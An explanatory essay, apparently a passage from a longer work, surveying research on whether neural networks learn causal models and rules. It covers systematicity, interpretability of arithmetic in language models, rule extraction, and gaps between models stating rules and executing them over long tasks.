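In this setting, an agent observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. A shift is an intervention on the environment's variables, such as fixing one at a value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent has information about which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible.

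Richens and Everitt showed that, for almost all tasks of this type, anyone who knows a zero-regret agent's decisions under every shift can work out the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect the score, including those the agent never observes. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and some weak arrows may be missing.

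The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. In a small version with the two-digit machine, an agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1. We announce that with probability q we will set X to 1, and otherwise we will set Y to 0. Let p be P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), which could not be calculated from the records. Y will then be 1 with probability q × p, and a good agent bets on 1 once this exceeds 1/2. If Y copies X, p is 1 and the agent should switch when q passes 1/2. If there is a hidden coin, p is 1/2 and the agent never has a reason to switch. An agent that switches at q = 0.625 is betting as if p were 0.8.

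The causal hierarchy theorem still applies. An agent trained only on matching digits has no basis for choosing the switching point, and Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Their result shows how much causal knowledge an agent needs to be reliable when conditions change. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without a period of trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

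The theorem's condition is demanding, because the agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. They also left out agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as most robots. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to such agents in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

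The model that Richens and Everitt recover gives the probability of each variable given its direct causes, but not the equations and background terms that counterfactuals require. For example, a useless drug and a drug that saves half of patients and kills the other half can have the same probabilities. An agent could therefore make perfect decisions under every shift without having learned enough to determine whether a particular patient died because of the drug.

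### What an agent must learn to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent facing new goals in an environment that stays the same must have learned a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps. By a world model they mean a good estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

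The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes its first move. For example, a robot faces a door that sometimes jams and can choose between two goals. It can press the left button and then have the door open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or press the right button and have it open on more than k. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. If it switches from the right button to the left when k reaches about 30, the door must open on roughly 30% of pushes.

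The error in an estimate of this kind is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals bring it down, even if the agent fails often. On the other hand, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

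In a test of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to it. The recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension requires goals about the real state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if the goals mention only what the agent observes, it can achieve them as well as possible without having learned how the underlying world works.

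This kind of world model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the likely results of the agent's own actions but may not specify how two variables that change at the same moment affect each other. An agent could learn how often storms and falling barometers occur together after each of its actions, and plan well with that, without learning which one affects the other.

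### Encoded in behaviour, not written down

Neither theorem shows that the agent contains an explicit model or could report one. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that someone with full access to the agent's choices could calculate the model from them. In the same way, an outsider who saw enough of the bank's approvals and refusals could work out the weights and the threshold of 225, even if the decisions came from a clerk who had learned the pattern by habit and could not state any formula.

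Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but have not shown that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An outside program extracts the model by giving the agent a long series of artificial goals. A robot could pass all of these tests and have no way to say why it pressed the left button, or it could give a reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

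The model the program extracts is also an estimate of how the environment behaves, not of the agent's internal calculation. It may supply a reason about the world, such as that the door jams on most pushes. But the reason for the robot's output depends on what happened inside the robot, and two robots with very different internals could make identical choices and yield identical models.

Richens and Everitt argue that we can extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently capable and robust controller of the system it controls. That holds in principle, but their procedure requires intervening on variables such as a disease or a symptom, so the investigator needs a list of the variables before starting. A robot that works from camera images comes with no such list, and recovering the hidden variables from the pixels is a separate problem.

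## How neural networks compute without explicit rules

Someone who sees enough of an agent's choices can sometimes calculate a causal model from them, but the model doesn't show how the agent's network computes. The network might apply a general rule, or it might have learned many separate cases that happen to fit one. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this difference makes neural networks poor models of the mind.

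### The systematicity argument

Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought and language systematicity, and thought a theory of the mind should explain it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the argument with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb.

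A symbolic system stores the names a and b and the relation R separately, together with a rule that any name can go on either side of R. A system that can represent aRb this way can therefore also represent bRa, unless its designer adds a special restriction to block it.

A network could instead store each sentence as a separate pattern, like an entry in a phrasebook. This may be the most efficient method for such a small language. But a phrasebook could just as easily contain only three of the four sentences, so it doesn't explain why everybody who knows one of them knows the rest.

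Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about networks in general makes systematic behaviour the expected result, though they did not deny that a network could behave that way. They thought networks might describe how a brain implements a symbolic system, much as circuit diagrams describe how a computer runs a program.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the other side of the debate, agreed that systematicity comes almost automatically in symbolic systems but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in networks. He proposed giving the network one list of numbers for each name (a "filler") and one for each position in the sentence (a "role"), then multiplying each filler's list by the list for its role.

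Suppose John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the role of seeing is (1, 1) and the role of being seen is (1, −1). We multiply each of a person's numbers by each of their role's numbers, then add the results for the two people:

| | John | Mary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John saw Mary | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 3, −3 | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| Mary saw John | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

No single number in the last column stands for John, but we can still find out who did the seeing by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. For the first sentence this gives (2, 1), which is John, and for the second (1, 3), which is Mary. Any name that can fill one role can also fill the other.

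So a distributed representation can have the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. In this example, though, a person created that structure by designing the multiplication. A standard network trained on examples may or may not learn anything similar.

### Practice with invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard network and changed its training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on a long series of small invented languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them.

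For example, the network might see that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue one and "kiki" a green one, that "dax blicket" means three red discs, and that "fep blicket" means three blue ones. It then has to translate "kiki blicket". The examples and the question form a single input. The meanings change from one language to the next, so the network can't succeed by memorizing what "blicket" means. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it has to work out each new language from the examples alone.

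Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and described one version of their network as "perfectly systematic". GPT-4, a large language model with far broader training, scored only 58% on the same task. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argued that earlier networks had failed at such tasks because ordinary training neither rewarded them for combining known parts in new ways nor gave them chances to practise doing so.

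Goodale and Mascarenhas re-tested the "perfectly systematic" version. They kept Lake and Baroni's test language, whose operations are "thrice", "surround" and "after" (which swaps the order of its two sides), and changed only the question. They generated 100 random questions and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. Under every assignment, the network answered the same 51 questions correctly and the same 25 incorrectly. On the other 24, the result depended on which word meant which colour.

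The network failed on some questions that were close to ones it could answer. It succeeded on questions of the form "green surround green after green thrice", but when the first colour was different, as in "red surround green after green thrice", it was right only 46% of the time. (The correct answer is three greens, then red, green, red.) Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the examples might have caused the errors. Shuffling the examples raised the figure to 64%. The choice of colour also mattered, although the language has the same rules for every colour. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62% of the time when it had to use green in a new way, but only 16% of the time when it had to do so with yellow.

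Goodale and Mascarenhas also replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. All the operations in its training had produced between two and eight discs. When they trained a new network without any operations that produced four discs, it couldn't reliably repeat a disc four times, although its training had included operations that produced three and five.

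Lake and Baroni had said that their method should work only when the test resembles the training, so they could have predicted the failure at nine repetitions. The failure still distinguishes the network from an explicit rule such as "repeat the disc n times", which covers nine repetitions as well as three.

A neural network can fail to combine operations even when they are of a kind it has practised and the questions are no longer than those in training. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure with two operations: f, which reverses the order of its two sides, and g, which keeps it. For questions that chained f, g and f, the network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases when asked them separately, but it never got the whole chain right. Its answers to the whole chain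 mostly matched the result of applying f three times. For g, f and g, it answered both parts correctly in 100% of cases and the whole chain in 2.6%.

This result is stronger evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim than the nine repetitions are, because the network was trained specifically to combine familiar parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already reported several examples in which the network did not combine parts reliably, but none in which it got the parts right and the whole wrong. Irie and Lake's defence came out before the 2026 tests, so it doesn't address them, but it suggests an obvious response, which is to include such chains in the training. Willkomm and colleagues reply that this would only add one more practised pattern. An experiment could settle whether practice on a wider range of chains would carry over to new ones.

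Nobody has yet given people the harder questions, but Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. It is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a disc three or five times but not four. They also argue that even a perfect score would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic.

### Plus and quus

A network that repeats discs correctly from two to eight times fits all its training examples. Those examples are consistent with the rule "repeat n times", but also with "repeat n times if n is between two and eight, and otherwise do something else".

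The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point about addition in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another operation, "quus":

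- x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits the definitions of both addition and quus, so your past sums give you no reason to answer 125 instead of 5. Doing more sums rules out this version of quus but not versions that differ from addition only at larger numbers.

One reply is that you were always disposed to say 125. The sceptic can ask how anyone knows that your disposition matches addition for numbers you have never tried. Another reply is that learners favour simple rules. Barman and colleagues answer that engineers can build in a preference for a particular rule, but that this doesn't give a model the general ability to follow rules. Kripke's own solution was that other people correct us when we go wrong. A language model taking a test answers a fixed list of questions without being corrected.

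The argument applies to people as much as to networks, so it can't show that networks are worse at following rules. But it shows that a perfect score on any finite test is consistent with more than one rule. For people, quus is a thought experiment, but trained networks do behave this way. Barman and colleagues found that models trained to add numbers up to a certain length were almost perfect within that length, but their accuracy dropped suddenly beyond it. They tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, but none removed the sudden drop.

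Researchers can check an explicit rule for such a clause by reading it, but to check a network they have to find out what it does internally when it adds.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models doing simple arithmetic. Their main example is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, given the problem 226 − 68. The model treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce 158 in one step and can't write out the digits in columns.

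To find the parts that matter, the researchers used interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's internal state on one input with its state on another. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but gave one component the state it has on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component was involved in the calculation. They then repeated the test on individual units. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most of the model's performance.

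Many of these units respond to patterns a person can recognize. One activates when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder on division. Each is a heuristic, a partial cue that usually points to the right answer but does not always match the correct rule.

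A few such cues can narrow down an answer quickly. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 whole numbers, of which 16 are even. Only three of those, 158, 168 and 178, also leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If another cue favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits them all. Each unit adds a little to the scores of the numbers it favours, rather than eliminating the others, and the model gives the number with the highest total.

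Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to at least one heuristic on their list. When they switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems where it should apply fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still solved most of them because other heuristics supported the same answers. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off the 25 units per layer that best fitted a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

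They also compared problems that Llama 3 8B got right with problems it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more relevant units on average, but those units together supported the correct answer less strongly. An explicit rule for subtraction can't fail this way, because its result doesn't depend on how strongly each part responds.

If this account is right, the true reason for the output "158" is a long list of small contributions to its score, none of which is the rule "take 68 away from 226". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama models use a common core of these heuristic neurons whether a problem is written in symbols, words or Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the states of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of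 the failures in addition and subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker because they drew up the list of heuristics by looking for patterns that made sense to them. A unit that responds to even answers may implement a separate heuristic, or it may be a small part of a more orderly procedure that nobody was looking for.

### Digits and dials

Some later studies found more order. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of units that each handle one digit of the answer. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the states of its ones-digit group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with the last digit from the second sum and the other two unchanged.

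The swap often failed to produce this clean result. In Llama 3 8B, it worked for 51% of additions with the ones digit, 33% with the tens and 68.5% with the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were between 15% and 33.5%. An average digit group in the 8B model also included about 60% of the available units in each layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5% for the whole calculation. The groups therefore show that the model treats digits partly separately, but they don't isolate a small mechanism.

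They also don't explain carrying. When the researchers replaced the ones-digit group's states with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model's answer tended towards 572 rather than 582. The new last digit transferred without the carry, which suggests that another part of the network handles carrying.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the internal states lie roughly along a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles. The position on one circle repeats every 100 numbers, and on the others every 10, 5 and 2. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock forward.

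For Kripke's sum, 68 + 57, the dials would work like this:

| Dial | 68 | 57 | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 57 | 25 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four results fit both 25 and 125. The straight part of the helix, which increases steadily with the number, distinguishes them.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the state for a number with the nearest point on the fitted helix, which they could describe with nine values. In GPT-J, one of the three models, this restored most of the full state's effect on the answer. The substitution worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and division without remainders, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. An orderly procedure doesn't guarantee accuracy, since GPT-J got only 80.5% of the additions right, while Llama 3.1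 8B got 98%.

These findings may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A unit that responds to even answers, for example, could be taking its input from the dial with a period of 2. Baeumel and colleagues found heuristics that matched the group's digit in some of the most important units of their digit groups, such as one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that the heuristics are parts of the digit-by-digit procedure, but they checked only a small sample by eye. Nikankin and colleagues regard dial-like patterns as only one part of a larger collection of cues.

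It is hard to give a reason for an output when experiments can support "many cues favoured 158", "the model worked out each digit" and "the model turned some dials". Each explanation correctly predicts the effects of some interventions, but none accounts for everything the models do.

### A network that learned to carry

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a very small network only to add five-digit numbers, then worked out its full procedure.

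The hard part of addition is carrying. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, a carry from the last pair of digits passes through all the others. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for that carry before it writes the first digit. An earlier network with one layer was about 99% accurate but failed on long chains of carries. Quirke and colleagues used two layers and added extra examples of these chains to the training data, because they are rare in random sums.

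They describe the procedure that the new network learned as follows:

1. **Sort each pair of digits.** A pair that adds up to 10 or more definitely produces a carry. A pair that adds up to 9 produces one only if it receives one from the right. Any lower total produces none.
2. **Settle the uncertain pairs.** Each 9 becomes a carry if the pair to its right produces one.
3. **Write the digits.** Add each pair, add 1 if there is a carry from the right, and keep the last digit.

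In 55555 + 44445, the pairs of digits add up to 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The 10 produces a carry, which turns each 9 in turn into a 10 that also carries, so the first digit of the answer is 1.

This procedure is close to an explicit rule. Quirke and colleagues mapped its steps onto 36 places in the network, each a single component at one position in the text, and switched these off to confirm what each did. The network made at most one error in a million sums. Seven more networks, trained on numbers of five, six or ten digits, learned the same procedure.

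The result shows that ordinary training can produce a general procedure, which counts against the claim that networks can only memorize cases. But the researchers' first two guesses about the procedure failed when tested, even though they had a complete mathematical description of the task and knew which cases were rare. Nobody has a comparable description of what a language model does when it reads a loan application. The researchers use "verified" to mean that interventions and tests support the explanation, not that they have proved the network correct for every possible sum.

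### Turning a network into if-then rules

Rule extraction avoids some of this detective work by having a program write the rules. The program takes a trained network and produces a list of if-then statements that give the same answers as far as possible. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, present an algorithm called ECLAIRE that uses the network's internal states to do this. It works in four steps:

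1. Run many examples through the network, and record the state of each layer and the network's final answer.
2. For each layer, fit a decision tree that predicts the answer from the layer's state. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so it can be rewritten as rules such as "if unit 12 is above 0.4 and unit 30 is below 0.1, answer yes".
3. Replace the conditions about units, which mean nothing to a reader. For each rule, fit another tree that predicts from the original inputs when the rule's conditions hold.
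4. Put the rules from all the layers together. For a new case, every rule whose conditions hold gets a vote, and the majority decides.

The researchers compared ECLAIRE with a simpler method that ignores the network's internal workings and fits one decision tree to its answers. The table shows the average number of rules each method produced and how often those rules matched the network's answers on new cases.

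| Task | ECLAIRE: rules | ECLAIRE: match | Simple method: rules | Simple method: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzle | 87 | 91.4% | 1 | 53% |
| Breast cancer subtype | 48 | 94.7% | 22 | 93% |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 396 | 87.4% | 58 | 85.4% |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 1,485 | 94.6% | 151 | 94.1% |
| Recognizing 26 letters | 1,219 | 55.7% | 468 | 60.3% |

A doctor could read 48 rules, but few people would get through 1,485. For MiniBooNE, the simple method matched the network almost as well with about a tenth as many rules as ECLAIRE, so most of ECLAIRE's rules added little. For letters, over a thousand rules agreed with the network only slightly more than half the time. A variant of ECLAIRE that also used the original inputs in step 2 raised agreement to 64.7%, with 1,842 rules. These networks were also small. The one for MiniBooNE had 248 units between its input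 and output, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that the number of rules grows with network size and the amount of data.

In the artificial puzzle, each case consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above a half. Four if-then rules cover every possibility, but ECLAIRE produced 87. It did find the right inputs, since its rules rarely used the other eight numbers, whereas the simple method found nothing useful.

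Part of the difficulty is that each condition in a rule compares a single input with a fixed number, so no rule can express "income + 5 × savings is at least 225". To imitate the bank's formula, a program would need many separate rules. One might approve applicants with an income above 75 and savings above 30, another those with an income above 100 and savings above 25, and further rules in between would cover applicants who qualify under neither. The list could match the bank's decisions very closely without containing the formula behind them.

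In the breast cancer task, the 48 rules disagree with the network for about one patient in nineteen, and so justify an answer the network did not give. Even when the answers match, the rules, like the analyst's formula for the bank, do not necessarily describe how the network reached its answer.

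## The gap between stating a rule and applying it

A language model can write out a rule when asked, which is much easier than extracting rules from its weights. If the model writes a correct formula and then calculates with it, a reader can check both the reason and the answer. But a model can also write a correct formula and then fail to follow it.

### Formulas for word problems

Barman and colleagues, who applied Kripke's argument about plus and quus to language models, also tested models on 214 pairs of school word problems. The problems in each pair have different stories and numbers but are solved by the same formula. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, while a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The formula for daily earnings is (a − b − c) ×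 d, which gives $18 for Janet and $3,485 for the laboratory.

The models first wrote a formula for Janet's problem, using a list of which letter stood for which quantity. In a separate request, they received their own formula with the laboratory's numbers and had to calculate the answer. They also solved the laboratory's problem without a formula. In the hardest version, the largest number in each problem had 13 digits.

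| | Solves directly | Applies its own formula | Applies its own formula to large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models score almost the same when they solve problems directly, but their scores differ by 15 points when they have to write a formula and use it.

Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the large numbers. A control experiment showed that most of this drop came from the model being bad at exact arithmetic with 13-digit numbers. Given the large-number problems with the value of each letter but no formula, it solved 45.3%, about the same as with its formula.

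All ten models in these experiments were open and had at most 70 billion weights. They had no calculator or other tools, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering. These models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current AI can do.

The gap can go in either direction. On 190 simpler addition and subtraction problems, SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, wrote the expected formula 45.8% of the time after seeing five worked examples, but gave the right number only 20% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right number more often (88.4%) than the expected formula (63.2%), though the marking may exaggerate this difference because it rejected correct formulas that weren't in the expected form.

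### Adding by a given rule

Barman and colleagues also gave the models a rule for addition that works for numbers of any length:

1. Add the last digits of the two numbers, plus any carry.
2. Write the last digit of the result in front of the answer so far, and keep the new carry.
3. Remove the last digit from both numbers and start again. When nothing is left, write any remaining carry in front.

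For 95 + 17, the first round adds 5 + 7, writes 2 and carries 1. The second adds 9 + 1 + 1, writes 1 and carries 1. The last carry goes in front, which makes 112.

The models had to record their progress after every round and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero.

Even the correct sums mostly did not come from the rule. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 had a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it removed the digits as instructed but wrote 0 for every digit of the answer. Its recorded steps lead to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, it got the carry right in 49.4% of rounds, about as often as guessing would, and only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own record. The record therefore can't be the reason for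 most of these answers. The model may have used something like the digit groups and heuristics that other researchers have found inside networks.

Oddly, the rule still helped. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got only 26% of sums right when it answered directly and 14% when it planned and calculated in its own way. Copying out the shrinking numbers may have helped the model track its position in the calculation.

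The same model did follow rules in another test, where the researchers supplied a geometrical criterion, such as one for when three points lie on a line, and asked yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-32B got 62% right, nearly always with a sound derivation. OLMo-2-32B got 57.4% right but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. Guessing would get 50% right, so one could tell very little from OLMo-2-32B's answers alone about whether it had used the criterion.

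*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem with written procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Among outputs that seemed to carry out exactly the required number of steps, only 36.9% had every step right.

### Defining a concept and using it

A definition is also a kind of rule, since it determines which cases a concept covers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked about the word, acknowledged that it didn't fit the scheme.

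The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A model that defines haikus perfectly but can't recognize one would pass an exam designed for people.

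The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed in 40% of attempts at each of two tasks, producing a requested example and editing one. For judging whether something was an example, the reported failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than a coin toss, which means about 27 or 28 wrong answers in 100.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, and then judge it in a separate request. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave conflicting answers only about 2% of the time, but it still failed at roughly half of the editing tasks.

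These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers also claim that people wouldn't fail in this way. They support this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

### Working out a rule and acting on it

In all these tests, the model either receives the rule or already knows it. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) created HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of text games in which the player has to discover a hidden rule and use it. A warrior must work out how to defeat a guardian from the accounts of earlier warriors. In one game, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed, and the guardian's role determines its colour. If the accounts show that colossal weapons defeat rangers and grey weapons defeat berserkers, a colossal grey weapon is needed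 to defeat a guardian who is both, even if no earlier warrior has met one. In other games the rule is about actions, such as whether to perform a ritual before or after buying the weapon.

The researchers scored how well each model could state the rule and how efficiently it played. If trying everything would take nine attempts, a player gets an efficiency score of 1 for succeeding on the first, 0.44 on the second and 0 on the ninth. Failures also score 0.

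Across six models and eight types of task, the correlation between the two scores was 0.54. For people it was 0.85, although only seven people took part. In the games about actions, the models' correlation was 0.36, which is weak enough to be due to chance.

A model with a low correlation may still be using the rule, just as people follow grammatical rules they can't state. But Zheng and colleagues found signs that the models sometimes copied instead. In one type of game, scores were highest when the model had seen only a few accounts, which often included the weapon it needed and not many others. Adding accounts lowered the score, though it would have helped a player who was working out the rule. In several other games, two of the models improved until the accounts were just sufficient to determine the rule, then stopped improving when the researchers doubled the number, as we would expect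 from a player who had worked out the rule.

GPT-5.4-mini also did better when it only had to name the answer than when it had to act on it in a game, by 0.10 for weapons and 0.27 for actions. Stricter marking of the games can't explain this, because they allow several attempts and the question allows only one. Qwen3.5-27B showed the same pattern for weapons, but in the games about actions, where it could learn by trial and error, it did slightly better by playing than by naming the answer.

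### How small errors compound

A model can understand a rule and still fail to carry it out, because a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing t steps correctly is p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from this that the chance of success drops to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

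| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Length at which the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test with short questions, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

By this reasoning, a model in the addition experiment that gets 90% of five-digit sums right should get about 0.9^7, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39%, so a steady rate of small errors would account for most of its decline. Llama-3.1-70B should have fallen to about 25% but fell to zero, so something else went wrong as well.

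To measure execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of five-letter words, and then a list of the words to look up and add. The prompt contains the plan and all the facts. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. (A model can add a list in groups, so it may not have worked strictly one step at a time.)

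These models wrote out their thinking first. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six steps. Barman and colleagues had switched thinking off, so their results don't conflict with GPT-5's or show that language models in general can't carry out a long procedure.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, but earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the chat history and found that the more errors a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made. Larger models did the same, but Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

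Some steps are also much harder than others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used a puzzle in which two equal blocks of counters swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for each move in a separate request. On larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. The difficult moves differed between models, so the strategy itself probably did not cause the errors.

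Voting among several attempts doesn't help on such moves. If a model is wrong 8% of the time, the majority of three attempts is wrong about 2% of the time. But if it makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé had the models work out eight moves ahead whenever their attempts disagreed, so that they could detect a bad move from the problems it caused later. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles of up to 195 moves, compared with 143 when it worked on each move in isolation.

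Recent tests gave mixed results. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carried out MD5, a procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in a 196-step transcript. The model made its arithmetic reliable by repeating each elementary calculation and comparing the results. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs for 3D scenes in which each stage must set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as it did on short chains. Its scores fell least when it used Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model run code and see the results.

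### Leaving the steps to a program

The addition rule that Qwen3-32B failed to follow is only a few lines of code, and a computer running it would add 35-digit numbers correctly every time. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models unable to carry out a puzzle's solution move by move can write a Python program that does so. The model only has to state the rule, and a computer applies it by running the program. Because the program produced the answer, it is also a faithful reason for the answer, as the bank's formula is for a refusal, though it may still be the wrong program for the problem.

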